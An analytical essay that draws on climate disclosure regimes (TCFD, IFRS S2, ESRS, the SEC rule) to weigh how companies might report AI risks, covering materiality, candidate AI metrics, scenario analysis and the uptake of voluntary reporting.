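Madison Condon made this argument about climate change in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020). A diversified fund can gain by pressing an oil company to cut emissions, even at the expense of that company's profits, if the fund's other holdings suffer less damage as a result. Jeffrey Gordon's *Systematic Stewardship* (2022) argues from portfolio theory that index funds should work to reduce market-wide shocks, because holding shares in many companies protects an investor against one company's bad luck but not against those shocks. John Coffee's *The Future of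 Disclosure* (2021) applies this reasoning to reporting, arguing that diversified investors want information about market-wide risks that someone picking individual shares might not need.

The argument can change the result in the AI example. Suppose $200 billion of the $500 billion in harm would fall on other listed companies. Investors who owned the whole market would then expect to lose $400 million a year, even if the developer never paid any compensation. The safeguard would save them $200 million and cost $150 million, so they would want it even though the developer's other shareholders would not.

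Critics doubt that universal owners will do much about it. Roberto Tallarita's *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023) points out that stock portfolios are a poor match for the places and people that climate change harms most, and that index fund managers have weak incentives and limited power to force costly changes on companies. Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock's *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs* (2023) argues that directors cannot readily sacrifice their company's value to help their shareholders' other investments, because they are expected under corporate law to serve their own company.

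These objections are at least as strong for AI. Even in the favourable version of the example, $600 million of the expected harm falls outside the stock market. Index funds have little influence over a developer that has not listed its shares. Technology companies also make up so much of the stock market that these funds have a great deal of money invested in AI's success. A universal owner may therefore fear a slowdown in AI more than an AI disaster.

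The present tests also give little weight to a universal owner's concerns. *TSC* concerned shareholder votes, and a diversified shareholder might well find harm outside the company important when voting on a safety proposal. But the formula in *Basic* measures an event against the company's own activity. The ISSB standards are stricter still, because a risk has to affect the reporting company's own prospects before anyone considers which facts investors need. A drafter who wants universal owners to have information about outside harm should expressly require companies to disclose it.

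### How policy makes outside harm a financial risk

Climate disclosure could work through investors largely because investors expected governments to act. Suppose a power company emits 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The warming harms people all over the world but costs the company almost nothing. If investors see a 50% chance of a $50 carbon charge on each tonne, the same emissions carry an expected cost of $250 million a year. (These figures are invented.) This is called transition risk, and it can move a share price before any law passes. EFRAG lists "regulatory changes addressing systemic risks" as a source of financial risk.

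Financial materiality therefore depends on politics. When a government drops a carbon tax, a coal company's emissions matter less to its investors but remain just as harmful to everyone else. Regulators can also use the concept to justify withdrawing disclosure rules. The SEC, which plans to rescind its climate rule, said that doing so would restore "a materiality-focused approach to securities regulation", according to S&P Global.

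*AI-Related Risk* reports a more hopeful view, common among supporters of ESG, that such harms are "pre-financial" and will eventually show up in a company's accounts. This is reasonable for a gradual problem such as biased hiring software, where complaints and lawsuits build up over time, but it offers little reassurance about a disaster that shows up in the accounts only when it happens.

Several policies could make AI's outside harm costly to developers earlier, but they differ greatly in strength:

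- *Fines.* California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which investors in a $100 billion company would hardly notice. The EU's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales. But a fine punishes a broken rule, and a company can follow every rule and still run a large risk.
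- *Liability.* If victims did not have to prove fault, the owners' expected loss in the example could rise from $20 million towards $200 million. It could not go higher, because a bankrupt company cannot pay more. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes a way round this. Courts would award punitive damages in smaller cases to reflect the larger disaster the company had risked, while it could still pay. They would have to estimate that risk, which would be very difficult.
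- *Compulsory insurance.* A fair premium for the full $500 billion would be $1 billion a year, so the developer would pay for the whole expected harm before any disaster. No insurer could offer that much cover. Cover of $50 billion would cost about $100 million a year.
- *Power to block a model.* If a developer expected $10 billion in sales from the model and saw a 20% chance that a regulator would ban it, the expected loss of sales would be $2 billion. That is ten times the most its owners could expect to lose in a year from the disaster itself.

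The last of these looks the most promising for a drafter who wants investors to care about dangerous capabilities. A credible threat to keep an unsafe model off the market would make safety test results financially material, so even the American test would cover them. Insurance would also create a new kind of expert reader. Partnership on AI counts insurers among the main users of incident reports and of the technical documents that accompany models. An insurer with $50 billion at stake would have a strong reason to study both.

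### Single or double materiality for AI

The case for using financial materiality alone is mostly practical. Courts and accountants have used versions of this standard for decades, and a report for one kind of reader can be short. Regulators and standard-setters who advised the ISSB also warned that information for other audiences could obscure what investors need. In the United States, the SEC's authority to require more than investors would find material is also disputed. Still, the ISSB describes investor reports as complementary to reports on a company's effects on people and the environment, and "not a replacement" for them.

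Double materiality is the better way to account for the $800 million that the owners' calculation leaves out. It applies whether or not a government has put a price on the harm, and it has survived political pressure better than the rest of the CSRD. When the EU cut the regime back, it dropped more than half of the required data but, as S&P Global notes, kept double materiality.

Its main weakness is that "other users" is a broad group. A trade union wants to know about jobs and a biosecurity charity wants to know about pathogens, and a company has much freedom to decide which of them a reasonable report should serve. The European Commission also lets companies leave out information if disclosing it would seriously harm their commercial position, and AI developers would surely try to use this exception. The assessment also takes a lot of work, and Arendt's *Revised European Sustainability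 Reporting Standards* says the cut in data points does not remove that work.

A third option, for the gravest AI risks, is to stop leaving it to the company to decide what is material. SB 53 does this with casualty and damage thresholds, which amount to an impact test with a fixed line. The Supreme Court rejected fixed thresholds in *Basic* because any single line will include some unimportant facts and miss some important ones. That is a good reason to avoid them when a mistake would mislead a shareholder, but a weaker one when a mistake could kill thousands of people and the company deciding what is material would bear only a fraction of the loss. A drafter could sensibly use financial materiality for AI's effects on the business and a fixed list of dangers for the harms that investors have too little reason to care about.

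## Choosing the contents: narrative, metrics and scenarios

Most of a climate report is narrative, such as an account of how the board oversees climate risk. Companies add metrics, above all their greenhouse gas emissions, and sometimes a scenario analysis, which describes how they would fare in different futures. The narrative is easy to adapt to AI, but no AI metric is yet as comparable across companies as tonnes of carbon dioxide, and there is no shared set of AI scenarios.

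### The eleven disclosures

The usual starting point is the eleven disclosures that the TCFD (2017) recommended. The table shows the main changes that later regimes made. The changes in IFRS S2 come from the IFRS Foundation's *Comparison IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures with the TCFD recommendations* (2023), and those in the revised ESRS come from EFRAG's *ESRS E1* (2026), the EU's climate standard. The SEC (2024) listed its own requirements when it adopted its rule.

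| Part | What the company discloses | Main later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 1. How the board oversees climate risks and opportunities | IFRS S2 adds how the company writes these duties into mandates and role descriptions. The SEC rule applies only if the board has such a role. |
| Governance | 2. What managers do to assess and manage them | The SEC rule covers material risks only. |
| Strategy | 3. Which risks and opportunities it has found over the short, medium and long term | IFRS S2 adds where they concentrate in the business and its value chain. The ESRS add whether each risk is physical or transition. |
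| Strategy | 4. How they affect its business, strategy and financial planning | IFRS S2 adds any plan for the shift to a low-carbon economy. The ESRS add the value of assets and revenue at risk. The SEC rule adds losses from severe weather. |
| Strategy | 5. How well its strategy would hold up in different scenarios, including one of 2°C or lower | IFRS S2 drops the named temperature. The ESRS make scenarios optional. The SEC rule covers only companies that already use them. |
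| Risk management | 6. How it identifies and assesses risks | IFRS S2 adds data sources and any change of method since the last report. |
| Risk management | 7. How it manages them | The ESRS add the emissions cut it expects from each type of measure. |
| Risk management | 8. How this fits into its overall risk management | IFRS S2 adds the same for opportunities. |
| Metrics and targets | 9. Which metrics it uses | IFRS S2 adds metrics for each industry. The ESRS add energy use, split into fossil, nuclear and renewable. |
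| Metrics and targets | 10. Scope 1 and 2 emissions, and Scope 3 if appropriate | IFRS S2 requires all three, but only where material. The SEC rule drops Scope 3. |
| Metrics and targets | 11. Its targets and its progress towards them | IFRS S2 adds whether a third party has validated each target. The ESRS add whether emissions targets are compatible with 1.5°C. |

A company can answer most of the first eight in words. Narrative is easy to write and suits almost any risk, which is why Partnership on AI could keep the same four headings. But two companies can publish the same paragraph about board oversight even if one board studies the subject monthly and the other hears about it once a year. Partnership on AI warns that readers are unlikely to care about long descriptions of internal structures. Its better questions are factual, such as who on the board is responsible for AI and what information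 the board receives.

Investors most want to know how much climate change will cost the company, and the regimes have had the most trouble with this. The SEC's proposal would have made companies show the effect of climate risks on each line of their financial statements, unless the total effect on a line was below 1%. According to JD Supra, the final rule dropped this requirement. IFRS S2 lets a company answer in words alone if it cannot separate the climate effect from other causes or the estimate would be too uncertain. The ESRS still require amounts, but Gregor (2026) notes in *Europe just simplified sustainability reporting* that companies have until 2030 to provide them.

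The difficulty is attribution. If a food company's costs rise after a bad harvest, nobody can say exactly how much of the rise is due to climate change. The SEC avoided this question by asking for losses from severe weather, whether or not climate change made the weather worse. An AI rule could similarly ask for the cost of all serious failures of important software, without asking the company to work out how much of each failure was caused by an AI model.

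### How emissions became a comparable number

An emissions figure starts with records that a company already keeps, such as fuel receipts and electricity bills. The company multiplies each quantity (the *activity data*) by an *emission factor*, a published figure for how much gas each unit releases:

*emissions = activity data × emission factor*

The company does this for each greenhouse gas separately, because some trap far more heat than others. It then multiplies the weight of each gas by its *global warming potential*, the warming that a tonne of the gas causes over 100 years compared with a tonne of carbon dioxide. The results are all in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, so the company can add them up. The ESRS require this for seven gases or groups of gases.

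Take a bakery that delivers bread in its own diesel vans. The quantities are invented and the factors are rounded but realistic.

| Source | Activity data | Calculation | Tonnes of CO₂ equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel, carbon dioxide | 10,000 litres | × 2.7 kg per litre | 27.0 |
| Diesel, nitrous oxide | 10,000 litres | × 0.12 g per litre × 273 | 0.3 |
| Refrigerant leak | 2 kg | × 1,530 | 3.1 |
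| **Scope 1 total** | | | **30.4** |
| Electricity (**Scope 2**) | 50,000 kWh | × 0.2 kg per kWh | **10.0** |

Scope 1 covers the bakery's own emissions, and Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the power it buys. The Scope 2 figure here is *location-based*, which means it uses the local grid's average emissions rate. If the bakery has a contract for wind power, it can also calculate a *market-based* figure, which might be zero. The ESRS require both figures. IFRS S2 requires the location-based figure and information about any such contracts.

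Companies' emissions figures are comparable partly because anyone who applies the same emission factors to the same receipts will get the same answer. A tonne of carbon dioxide also causes the same warming whether it comes from a bakery or a steelworks, so it makes sense to say that one company emits a thousand times as much as another.

Even so, companies have to decide which sites count as theirs. Suppose a company owns 40% of a refinery that emits 1 million tonnes a year, and runs it day to day for a majority owner. Under the *operational control* method, it reports the full million tonnes. Under *equity share* it reports 400,000, and under *financial control* it reports none, because the majority owner controls the finances. EFRAG's draft of the revised ESRS made financial control the rule, with a second calculation where it gave a misleading picture, but the European Commission let companies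 choose among all three methods.

Gregor, who took part in the debates on EFRAG's Sustainability Reporting Board, argues that the Commission kept the flexibility and "scrapped the discipline", so companies can pick whichever method makes their emissions look smallest. The Commission said it wanted to match global standards more closely. Companies must still describe their method and report emissions from the group covered by their accounts separately from any others. This helps careful readers, but the emissions of a refinery excluded by the chosen method would still be missing. Even if everyone agreed on what to count, an AI metric would also need a rule on how to treat joint ventures and subsidiaries.

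### Why Scope 3 is less reliable

Scope 3 covers all other emissions in the value chain, from those of suppliers to those of customers using the product. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the accounting standard that all these regimes draw on, divides it into 15 categories. Scope 3 is often the largest part of a company's total emissions, and it is the least certain part because the company is estimating what happens in other people's businesses.

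Suppose the bakery spends $500,000 a year on flour and does not know how its farmers grow their wheat. It can estimate the flour's emissions by multiplying its spending by an average emissions factor. If published factors range from 1 to 2 kg of emissions per dollar, the estimate could be anywhere from 500 to 1,000 tonnes. That 500-tonne gap is more than ten times the bakery's Scope 1 and 2 emissions combined. And if the bakery switches to flour from a farm with lower emissions and pays 10% more for it, the estimate rises by 10% even though the flour's actual emissions fall.

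Scope 3 also leads many companies to count the same gas. When the bakery burns a litre of diesel, it counts the 2.7 kg of carbon dioxide in its Scope 1. The oil company that sold the diesel counts it in Scope 3, as do a café that buys the bread and a bank that lends to the bakery. This overlap is deliberate, because all four have some influence over the emissions and could lose money if a carbon tax made diesel expensive. But an investor who adds up the four reports will get four times the true amount.

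The regimes treat Scope 3 emissions differently. The SEC dropped them from its rule after business groups said they would be hard to calculate (Ho, 2024, *SEC Scales Back Requirements in Final Climate Disclosure Rule*). The ISSB kept them and requires companies to explain their methods and assumptions. It later allowed some relief, and from 2026 companies can limit the investments category to "financed emissions", broadly those of the businesses they lend to or invest in (Accounting Today, *ISSB amends greenhouse gas disclosure requirements*). The ESRS require companies to report figures only for the categories that are significant for them, and to make a complete new estimate at least every three years.

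The ESRS also require companies, where applicable, to report emissions from the cloud computing and data centre services they buy as a separate line within Scope 3. If a company relies heavily on AI models run by others, its AI use might therefore appear in its carbon accounts before any standard requires it to report on the AI itself.

In 2021 the TCFD encouraged all companies to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions, whether or not they were material. IFRS S2 requires them only if they are material, as the SEC rule would have. According to S&P Global, SEC officials told reporters that they did not know how many companies would report emissions, because each would decide for itself whether its emissions were material. This is a serious drawback, because a comparable number is much less useful if half the companies in an industry leave it out.

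### Scenario analysis step by step

Emissions describe the past year. Scenario analysis is an attempt to describe risks that may take decades to arrive, when no single forecast would be credible. A company usually goes through five steps:

1. It chooses contrasting futures, such as one with strict climate policy and one with severe warming.
2. It turns each future into figures, such as a carbon price or the frequency of floods.
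3. It applies the figures to its own factories, suppliers and sales.
4. It estimates the effect on its finances, and how far it could adapt.
5. It publishes the assumptions and results, and says what it will do differently.

A hypothetical cement maker emits 1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, pays a carbon price of $20 a tonne and earns a profit of $100 million. It assumes it could pass half of any extra cost on to its customers.

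| | Current policies continue | Warming held to 1.5°C |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon price in 2035 | $30 | $140 |
| Extra cost | $10 million | $120 million |
| Share the company bears | $5 million | $60 million |
| Profit | $95 million | $40 million |

The company does not have to say which future is more likely. An investor who expects strict policy can use the right-hand column, and one who doubts it can use the left. But the result depends heavily on assumptions that the company chooses. If it had assumed that it could pass on 90% of the extra cost, its profit in the strict scenario would be $88 million, and its risk would seem small.

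Companies that published such exercises often found that they were in good shape. ExxonMobil reported in 2018 that its proved reserves faced little risk in scenarios that held warming to 2°C, largely because it expected to have produced most of those reserves by 2040. This may well have been true of the reserves, but investors learned much less about what the business would be worth afterwards. Many other companies published only a few sentences naming the scenarios they had used, or nothing at all. The TCFD (2022) reviewed more than 1,400 large companies and found that 80% made at least one of the eleven disclosures for 2021, but only 4% made all of them. Companies left out scenario analysis most often.

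Managers have good reasons to keep their disclosures bland, because candid scenarios can frighten lenders, help competitors and give lawyers material for a lawsuit if the company later fails. The SEC tried to reduce the risk of lawsuits. Its fact sheet, *The Enhancement and Standardization of Climate-Related Disclosures* (2024), describes a safe harbour that would have protected companies from private lawsuits over scenario analysis, though not over statements of historical fact. Under the revised ESRS, which offer milder protection, a company has not made a reporting error if it later changes a reasonable estimate of financial effects because it has new information.

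The ESRS also contain a sensible compromise on the choice of scenarios. A company does not have to use any, but if it does, it must say whether it included a high-emission scenario for physical risk and a 1.5°C scenario for transition risk. It can still test itself only against mild scenarios, but readers will be able to see that it did.

### Testing five AI metrics

Partnership on AI admits that metrics for AI's risks and effects "are in the early stages of development", and that many of those risks and effects are unsuited to numbers. It asks companies to judge which metrics would help readers. This describes the field fairly, but leaving the choice to each company will produce reports that nobody can compare. A metric needs a shared definition, must mean the same thing at different companies, and should be hard to improve without making people safer. The five obvious candidates meet these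 criteria to different degrees.

| Metric | Shared definition? | Comparable? | Hard to game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Largely | Yes, as a measure of scale | Fairly |
| Evaluation results | For each test | Only under identical conditions | No, if developers test their own models |
| Incident counts | No | No | No |
| Safety spending | No | No | No |
| Revenue from high-risk uses | Only if a rule lists the uses | Partly | Fairly, if sales records show the use |

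*Training compute*, the number of calculations used to train a model, is the closest metric to emissions because a company can work it out from records. If 10,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40% of full speed for 90 days, they perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶. Some details are disputed, such as whether to include the compute used to generate training data. The larger problem is that compute measures a model's size and not its danger. Adding good safeguards to a model does not reduce its training compute. Training methods also improve, so a developer next year may build an equally dangerous model with much less compute.

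*Evaluation results* come closer to what readers want to know. An evaluator might give a model a series of hacking tasks and report how many it completes. But the score depends on the model's tools, the wording of the tasks and the number of attempts allowed. If a model succeeds at a task on 20% of attempts, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A developer could truthfully publish either figure, and would probably prefer the higher one when advertising the model's abilities and the lower one when reporting its dangers. The best remedy is for an outside body to run the same unpublished test, in the same way, on every developer's model.

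*Incident counts* look simple, and Partnership on AI lists incident reports among its possible metrics. Two hypothetical banks, Alder and Birch, use the same AI tools and experience the same events over a year.

| What happened at each bank | Alder counts | Birch counts |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty update made a loan-screening model wrongly reject 300 people | 300 | 1 |
| 20 customers complained of harmful advice from a chatbot, and staff confirmed 5 of the complaints | 20 | 5 |
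| Filters blocked 4 attempts to use an AI tool for fraud | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **324** | **6** |

Alder counts every person affected, every complaint and every near miss. Birch counts each cause once, and only if staff have confirmed that someone came to harm. Both banks are being honest, but Alder appears 54 times worse. If investors punish Alder for this, it will probably switch to Birch's method.

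The EU has just had this argument over discrimination and other human rights incidents. The revised ESRS count only incidents that are "substantiated" and verified, so a complaint or a pending lawsuit is not enough. IBR-IRE's *EC Delegated Regulation on Revised ESRS vs EFRAG Technical Advice* (2026), from the Belgian auditors' institute, says this should reduce reporting of unfounded complaints, but that each company will need clear criteria for what counts as verified. Gregor objects that companies now have almost unlimited freedom over which incidents to report.

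With a threshold of this kind, a company can lower its count by investigating less. If Birch had never looked into the 20 complaints, it would have reported one incident instead of six. A better AI rule would require both the number of complaints and the number confirmed, and specify whether to count people, events or causes. Counting only very serious incidents would make them harder to hide, but they are so rare that nearly every company would report zero in nearly every year, including some that were merely lucky.

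*Safety spending* is a worse metric. Partnership on AI suggests that companies disclose the people, budget and time they devote to managing AI's risks, but no clear line separates safety work from ordinary product development. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. A developer with a research budget of $2 billion might honestly put its safety spending at $50 million or at $500 million. It could also raise the figure by paying more for the same work.

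*Revenue from high-risk uses* has a good climate precedent. Under the ESRS, companies that face material transition risk disclose any revenue from customers in coal, oil and gas. Revenue figures come from accounts that auditors already check. Partnership on AI's examples of high-risk AI uses include defence, hiring, law enforcement, border control and mental health advice. Its list ends with an open category for anything else that poses elevated risks, whereas a disclosure rule would need a closed list.

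Even then, many AI companies do not know what their customers do. Suppose a developer has sales of $1 billion, of which $50 million comes directly from police forces and power companies and $300 million through resellers whose customers it cannot identify. The high-risk share of its sales could be anywhere from 5% to 35%. The rule should therefore require developers to report the unknown share as well. A metric based on sales would also omit free users, who may be just as dangerous as paying ones.

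AI risk has no common unit equivalent to the tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent used in climate disclosure. A wrongly refused loan, a leaked medical record and a stolen model cannot be added together, because no published factor converts one into another. A drafter would do better to require a few separate, tightly defined numbers than to look for a single score.

Standard-setters can write such definitions, but the work is slow. ISSB staff called detailed metrics and the instructions for calculating them the "most technically challenging aspect" of their industry standards. They considered revising only the list of topics in each standard, to allow more time to agree on metrics, but advised against it because investors wanted comparable figures. The ISSB's revision of its technology standards will therefore include metrics.

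Until then, a company reporting on AI under the CSRD has to choose its own metrics. EFRAG's *ESRS 1* (2026) requires such metrics to be relevant, be based on reasonable and verifiable assumptions, and come with enough context. A bank could meet all these conditions with a metric that no other bank uses.

### Outside models and misuse as AI's Scope 3

Much of the risk from AI, like most emissions, arises outside the reporting company. A hospital that runs its booking system on another company's model has an upstream risk, because the model might fail or become unavailable. The model's developer has a downstream risk, because some of the model's users might be criminals. Scope 3 emissions reporting also covers both upstream and downstream sources, so regulators may be tempted to copy it for AI.

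An AI version of the upstream half of Scope 3 could work well. A deployer can report which outside models it relies on, what share of its revenue would stop without them and how long it would take to switch. Double counting, which distorts Scope 3 totals, would be useful here. If 40 banks each report that a third of their lending depends on the same model, a regulator learns that one fault could disrupt all 40. The reports would have to name the supplier, which some contracts may forbid and some companies would rather avoid.

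Deployers would also struggle to get information from large AI developers, which have little reason to answer a small customer's questionnaire. Under the revised ESRS, IBR-IRE explains, a company that cannot get data from its value chain must, for the first three years, say what it did to obtain the data, why it failed and how it plans to get the data in future. A similar rule for AI would show investors which developers refuse to answer their customers' questions.

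The downstream half is much harder to copy. An oil company can estimate its customers' emissions because nearly every litre of diesel releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide when burned. An AI developer has no similar figure for the harm caused per conversation. Suppose a model has a billion conversations in a year and one in a million helps a criminal. Of those 1,000 conversations, 999 might each cause $1,000 of harm and the last might cause $1 billion. The average would be about $1 million, although no conversation caused close to that amount, and nobody could have calculated it before the worst one happened. The developer can also count only the misuse it detects, and it may detect almost none if it has published the model's weights, which let anyone run the model on their own computers.

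For downstream misuse, a developer should report what it can observe: how many accounts it has closed for misuse, what kinds of misuse it found, and what share of the model's use it can monitor. Like an incident count, the number of closed accounts is flawed because it rises when a developer looks harder. The share of use it can monitor is more informative, because readers can use it to judge how much misuse the other figures might miss.

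### Who would write the AI scenarios

Companies doing climate scenario analysis could use existing scenarios instead of writing their own. Research groups had spent years developing emissions pathways, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviewed and made into a common reference. The International Energy Agency (IEA) published projections of demand for oil, gas and coal under different policies. From 2020, a network of central banks and supervisors added scenarios for the financial sector, with carbon prices and economic growth by country. A cement maker could take its 2035 carbon price from one of these scenarios, and an investor could check whether it had chosen a scenario that was easy on the company.

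AI has nothing comparable. Like the IPCC's reports, the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by about 30 governments, reviews the research, but it contains no prices or dates that a finance department could use. In 2023, the UK's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030, but these were stories for policymakers and contained few numbers. None of the ten disclosures in Partnership on AI's draft includes scenario analysis, though the draft does include questions about effects over the short, medium and long term.

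Long-range scenarios would also be harder to write for AI than for climate. Climate scenarios rely on shared physics linking emissions to temperature, so they differ mainly in their assumptions about policy and technology. AI experts disagree about what the systems will be able to do in three years, and a set of scenarios could be out of date before companies had finished applying it. Frontier developers know the most about what is coming, but they have a conflict of interest and should not write the scenarios that investors will use to judge them.

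A more practical template is the bank stress test, in which a supervisor describes one bad event and every bank calculates what it would lose. Suppose a financial regulator asks companies what would happen if their main AI supplier withdrew its model for 60 days. A software company has annual sales of $200 million, and 60% of that comes from a product that runs on its supplier's model.

- With no backup, it loses $120 million × 60/365, or about $20 million in sales.
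- With a tested backup that takes ten days to switch on, it loses about $3 million.

Every company answers the same question, and none has to predict the future of AI to do so. A company can improve its result by preparing a backup, which is what the regulator would want. A regulator could set a new event each year, such as a court ruling that makes developers liable for misuse, and government bodies that test AI models could advise on which events are plausible. Such tests would reveal a good deal about how companies depend on AI. They would be less useful for assessing the gravest dangers, because the company's loss is again only a small part of the harm.

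## Starting with voluntary reporting: what uptake shows

After choosing what a report should contain, a drafter has to decide whether to require companies to publish it or start by asking them to, as the TCFD did. In 2017 few companies had published a climate scenario analysis, and no regulator knew which of the eleven disclosures would work in practice. Starting with voluntary reporting gave companies and regulators time to learn, and it needed no new law. But it also let companies leave out any disclosure they preferred not to make, and those with the most to hide had the strongest reason to do so.

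People who cite figures for how far climate reporting spread often mix up three measures.

| What people count | Latest figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that declared support for the TCFD | More than 4,850 by October 2023 | Whether they reported anything |
| Large companies that reported particular items | 58% reported at least five of the eleven for 2022, and 4% reported all | Whether the reports were any good |
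| Jurisdictions that adopted the ISSB standards | 35 by July 2026 | Which companies must report, and when |

### Declared support

About 100 chief executives signed a statement of support when the TCFD published its recommendations in June 2017. By February 2020 it had more than 1,000 supporters, and that number more than quadrupled before the task force disbanded. But supporters did not have to publish a report, and some were governments and civil society groups, which have no shareholders to report to.

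One popular statistic combines support with reporting. Regulation Tomorrow (2023) cites the TCFD's finding that 97 of the world's 100 largest companies had declared support for the recommendations, reported in line with them, or both. A company that declared support but published nothing counts the same as one that reported all eleven recommended disclosures.

### What companies reported

The TCFD's *2023 Status Report* (2023) is more informative. The TCFD used software to search more than 19,000 reports from 1,365 large companies for text matching each of the eleven disclosures. Companies made an average of 3.2 of these disclosures for 2020 and 5.3 for 2022. The IFRS Foundation's *Progress on Corporate Climate-related Disclosures* (2024) then applied the same software to a broader group of 3,814 companies.

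| Disclosure | Large companies, 2020 | Large companies, 2022 | Broader group, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Board oversight | 39% | 64% | 55% |
| 2. Managers' role | 23% | 44% | 34% |
| 3. Risks and opportunities | 36% | 62% | 38% |
| 4. Effect on business, strategy and financial planning | 26% | 43% | 37% |
| 5. Resilience in different scenarios | 4% | 11% | 11% |
| 6. How it identifies and assesses risks | 14% | 36% | 28% |
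| 7. How it manages risks | 19% | 39% | 34% |
| 8. Link to overall risk management | 11% | 25% | 18% |
| 9. Metrics | 58% | 71% | 54% |
| 10. Emissions | 50% | 66% | 63% |
| 11. Targets | 42% | 66% | 53% |
| **At least five** | **18%** | **58%** | **44%** |
| **All eleven** | **0%** | **4%** | **2–3%** |

The lower figures in the last column do not mean that reporting declined. Asian and Pacific companies, which tended to report less than European ones, made up about 46% of the broader group but only 20% of the TCFD's. Within the broader group, the share reporting at least five items rose from 38% for 2022 to 44% for 2023. The TCFD also changed its software in 2023 and warned readers not to compare the results with those in its earlier reports. So the unchanged share of companies it found making all eleven disclosures, 4% for both 2021 and 2022, is not good evidence that progress had stopped.

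Only 11% of companies reported on resilience under scenarios, so no more than 11% could have reported all eleven disclosures. In a TCFD survey of more than 200 companies, nearly 90% rated the resilience disclosure somewhat or very difficult. Difficulty probably doesn't fully explain the low rate. Energy companies made more of the disclosures than companies in any other industry, and some oil companies have planned with scenarios for decades, but only 16% of energy companies reported on resilience for 2022.

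Companies also chose where to publish. The TCFD had asked for disclosures in financial filings, where a false statement carries more legal risk, but for 2022, large companies were four times as likely to put them in sustainability and annual reports as in those filings.

### Why investors did not punish silence

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, developed a theory under which voluntary disclosure should have been enough. Suppose four otherwise identical companies know that climate change will cost them $10 million, $20 million, $30 million and $40 million respectively. Investors know the four figures but not which figure belongs to which company.

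1. Investors assume the average, $25 million, for each. The $10 million company publishes its figure because it will look better.
2. The average for the three silent companies is now $30 million, so the $20 million company publishes too.
3. The average for the last two is $35 million, so the $30 million company publishes.
4. Investors can now work out that the silent company is the one facing a $40 million loss.

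The argument that companies will disclose without a regulator requiring it assumes that investors know each company has a figure to publish. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument can fail when some companies may not have the information, because a silent company might be hiding bad news or might never have collected the information.

This fits the TCFD's results fairly well. Investors know that any company can calculate its emissions, and data firms publish estimates for companies that don't report them, so a company gains little by withholding its figures. In contrast, 89% of large companies published no scenario analysis for 2022, and investors could not tell which of them had done one and withheld it because the results were unfavorable.

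### Did the TCFD cause the increase?

Companies might have written more about climate change after 2017 even without the TCFD, since investors and the press were already asking about it. Hejrani tried to separate the TCFD's effect from that of this outside pressure in *Climate Reporting Based on Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) Framework*, a doctoral working paper from the University of Auckland. The paper uses language-processing software to measure climate disclosure in US companies' annual reports from 2011 to 2023, and compares companies that supported the TCFD with those that did not.

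The method is called *difference-in-differences*. In an invented example, supporters went from 10 climate passages per report before 2017 to 18 afterwards, while other companies went from 8 to 12. Supporters added eight passages, but four of those probably reflect a trend that affected all companies, so the estimated effect of supporting the TCFD is the remaining four.

Hejrani found that supporters increased their disclosure significantly more than other companies did, both overall and on governance, strategy and risk management, but found no significant difference on metrics. This seems to conflict with the TCFD's figures, in which metrics, emissions and targets were the most common items. Hejrani attributes the result to older standards, which had emphasised emissions before 2017, and to US rules that already required many companies to report them. If so, companies were already in the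 practice of reporting emissions, and the TCFD mostly added narrative disclosure.

An important weakness of the study is that companies chose whether to support the TCFD, and one that already planned to write more about climate change would be more likely to sign. The method accounts for fixed differences between supporters and non-supporters, but not for such plans. The results also varied by industry. In finance, supporters disclosed about twice as much as non-supporters, but in chemicals they disclosed about the same amount and in energy slightly less.

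More recent data also show that companies find it easier to provide narrative than numbers. CDP (2026), a non-profit that collects environmental data from companies through a questionnaire, analysed 10,413 responses from 2025. It found that 88% of the companies answered every governance question that matched IFRS S2, but only 31% answered every question on metrics. These companies chose to respond, so the figures for companies in general are probably lower.

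### How the UK and New Zealand made reporting compulsory

The TCFD may have achieved more by giving governments a text to copy than by persuading companies directly. By 2023, 19 jurisdictions with close to 60% of the world's GDP had adopted or proposed requirements based on that text.

From January 2021, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) applied the TCFD's recommendations on a comply-or-explain basis to companies with a premium listing, the most demanding listing category. Parliament then approved a legal duty to report for financial years starting on or after 6 April 2022. It covers listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees, as well as private companies with more than 500 employees and over £500 million in turnover. Directors can leave out some items if they reasonably believe that readers do not need them to understand the business and they explain why.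 These items include scenario analysis, which most companies that reported voluntarily had left out.

New Zealand passed its law in October 2021, and large listed companies and financial institutions have had to follow a national climate standard since 2023.

Legal pressure probably led more companies to report the harder items, but the evidence is limited. For 2022, only 24% of large European companies reported on resilience, though that was still more than the 6% in North America. European companies faced more legal pressure, but their investors may also have cared more about climate change.

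### What it means to adopt the ISSB standards

Most governments that now want compulsory climate reporting start from the ISSB standards. Counts of how many have adopted them differ because definitions of adoption differ.

| Who counted | When | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFRS Foundation | September 2024 | 30 | Jurisdictions that had decided to use the standards or were taking steps to introduce them |
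| IFRS Foundation | June 2025 | 36 | Jurisdictions that had adopted or used them, or were finalising steps to do so |
| The ISSB's chair | May 2026 | 42 | Jurisdictions adopting them or committed to doing so |
| S&P Global | July 2026 | 35 | Jurisdictions that had adopted them, on a voluntary or compulsory basis |

S&P Global counted another 11 jurisdictions that planned to adopt the standards, which would bring its total to 46. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, said the IFRS Foundation's count of 36 included jurisdictions that were still consulting, so the lower S&P figure for 2026 does not mean that countries had dropped out.

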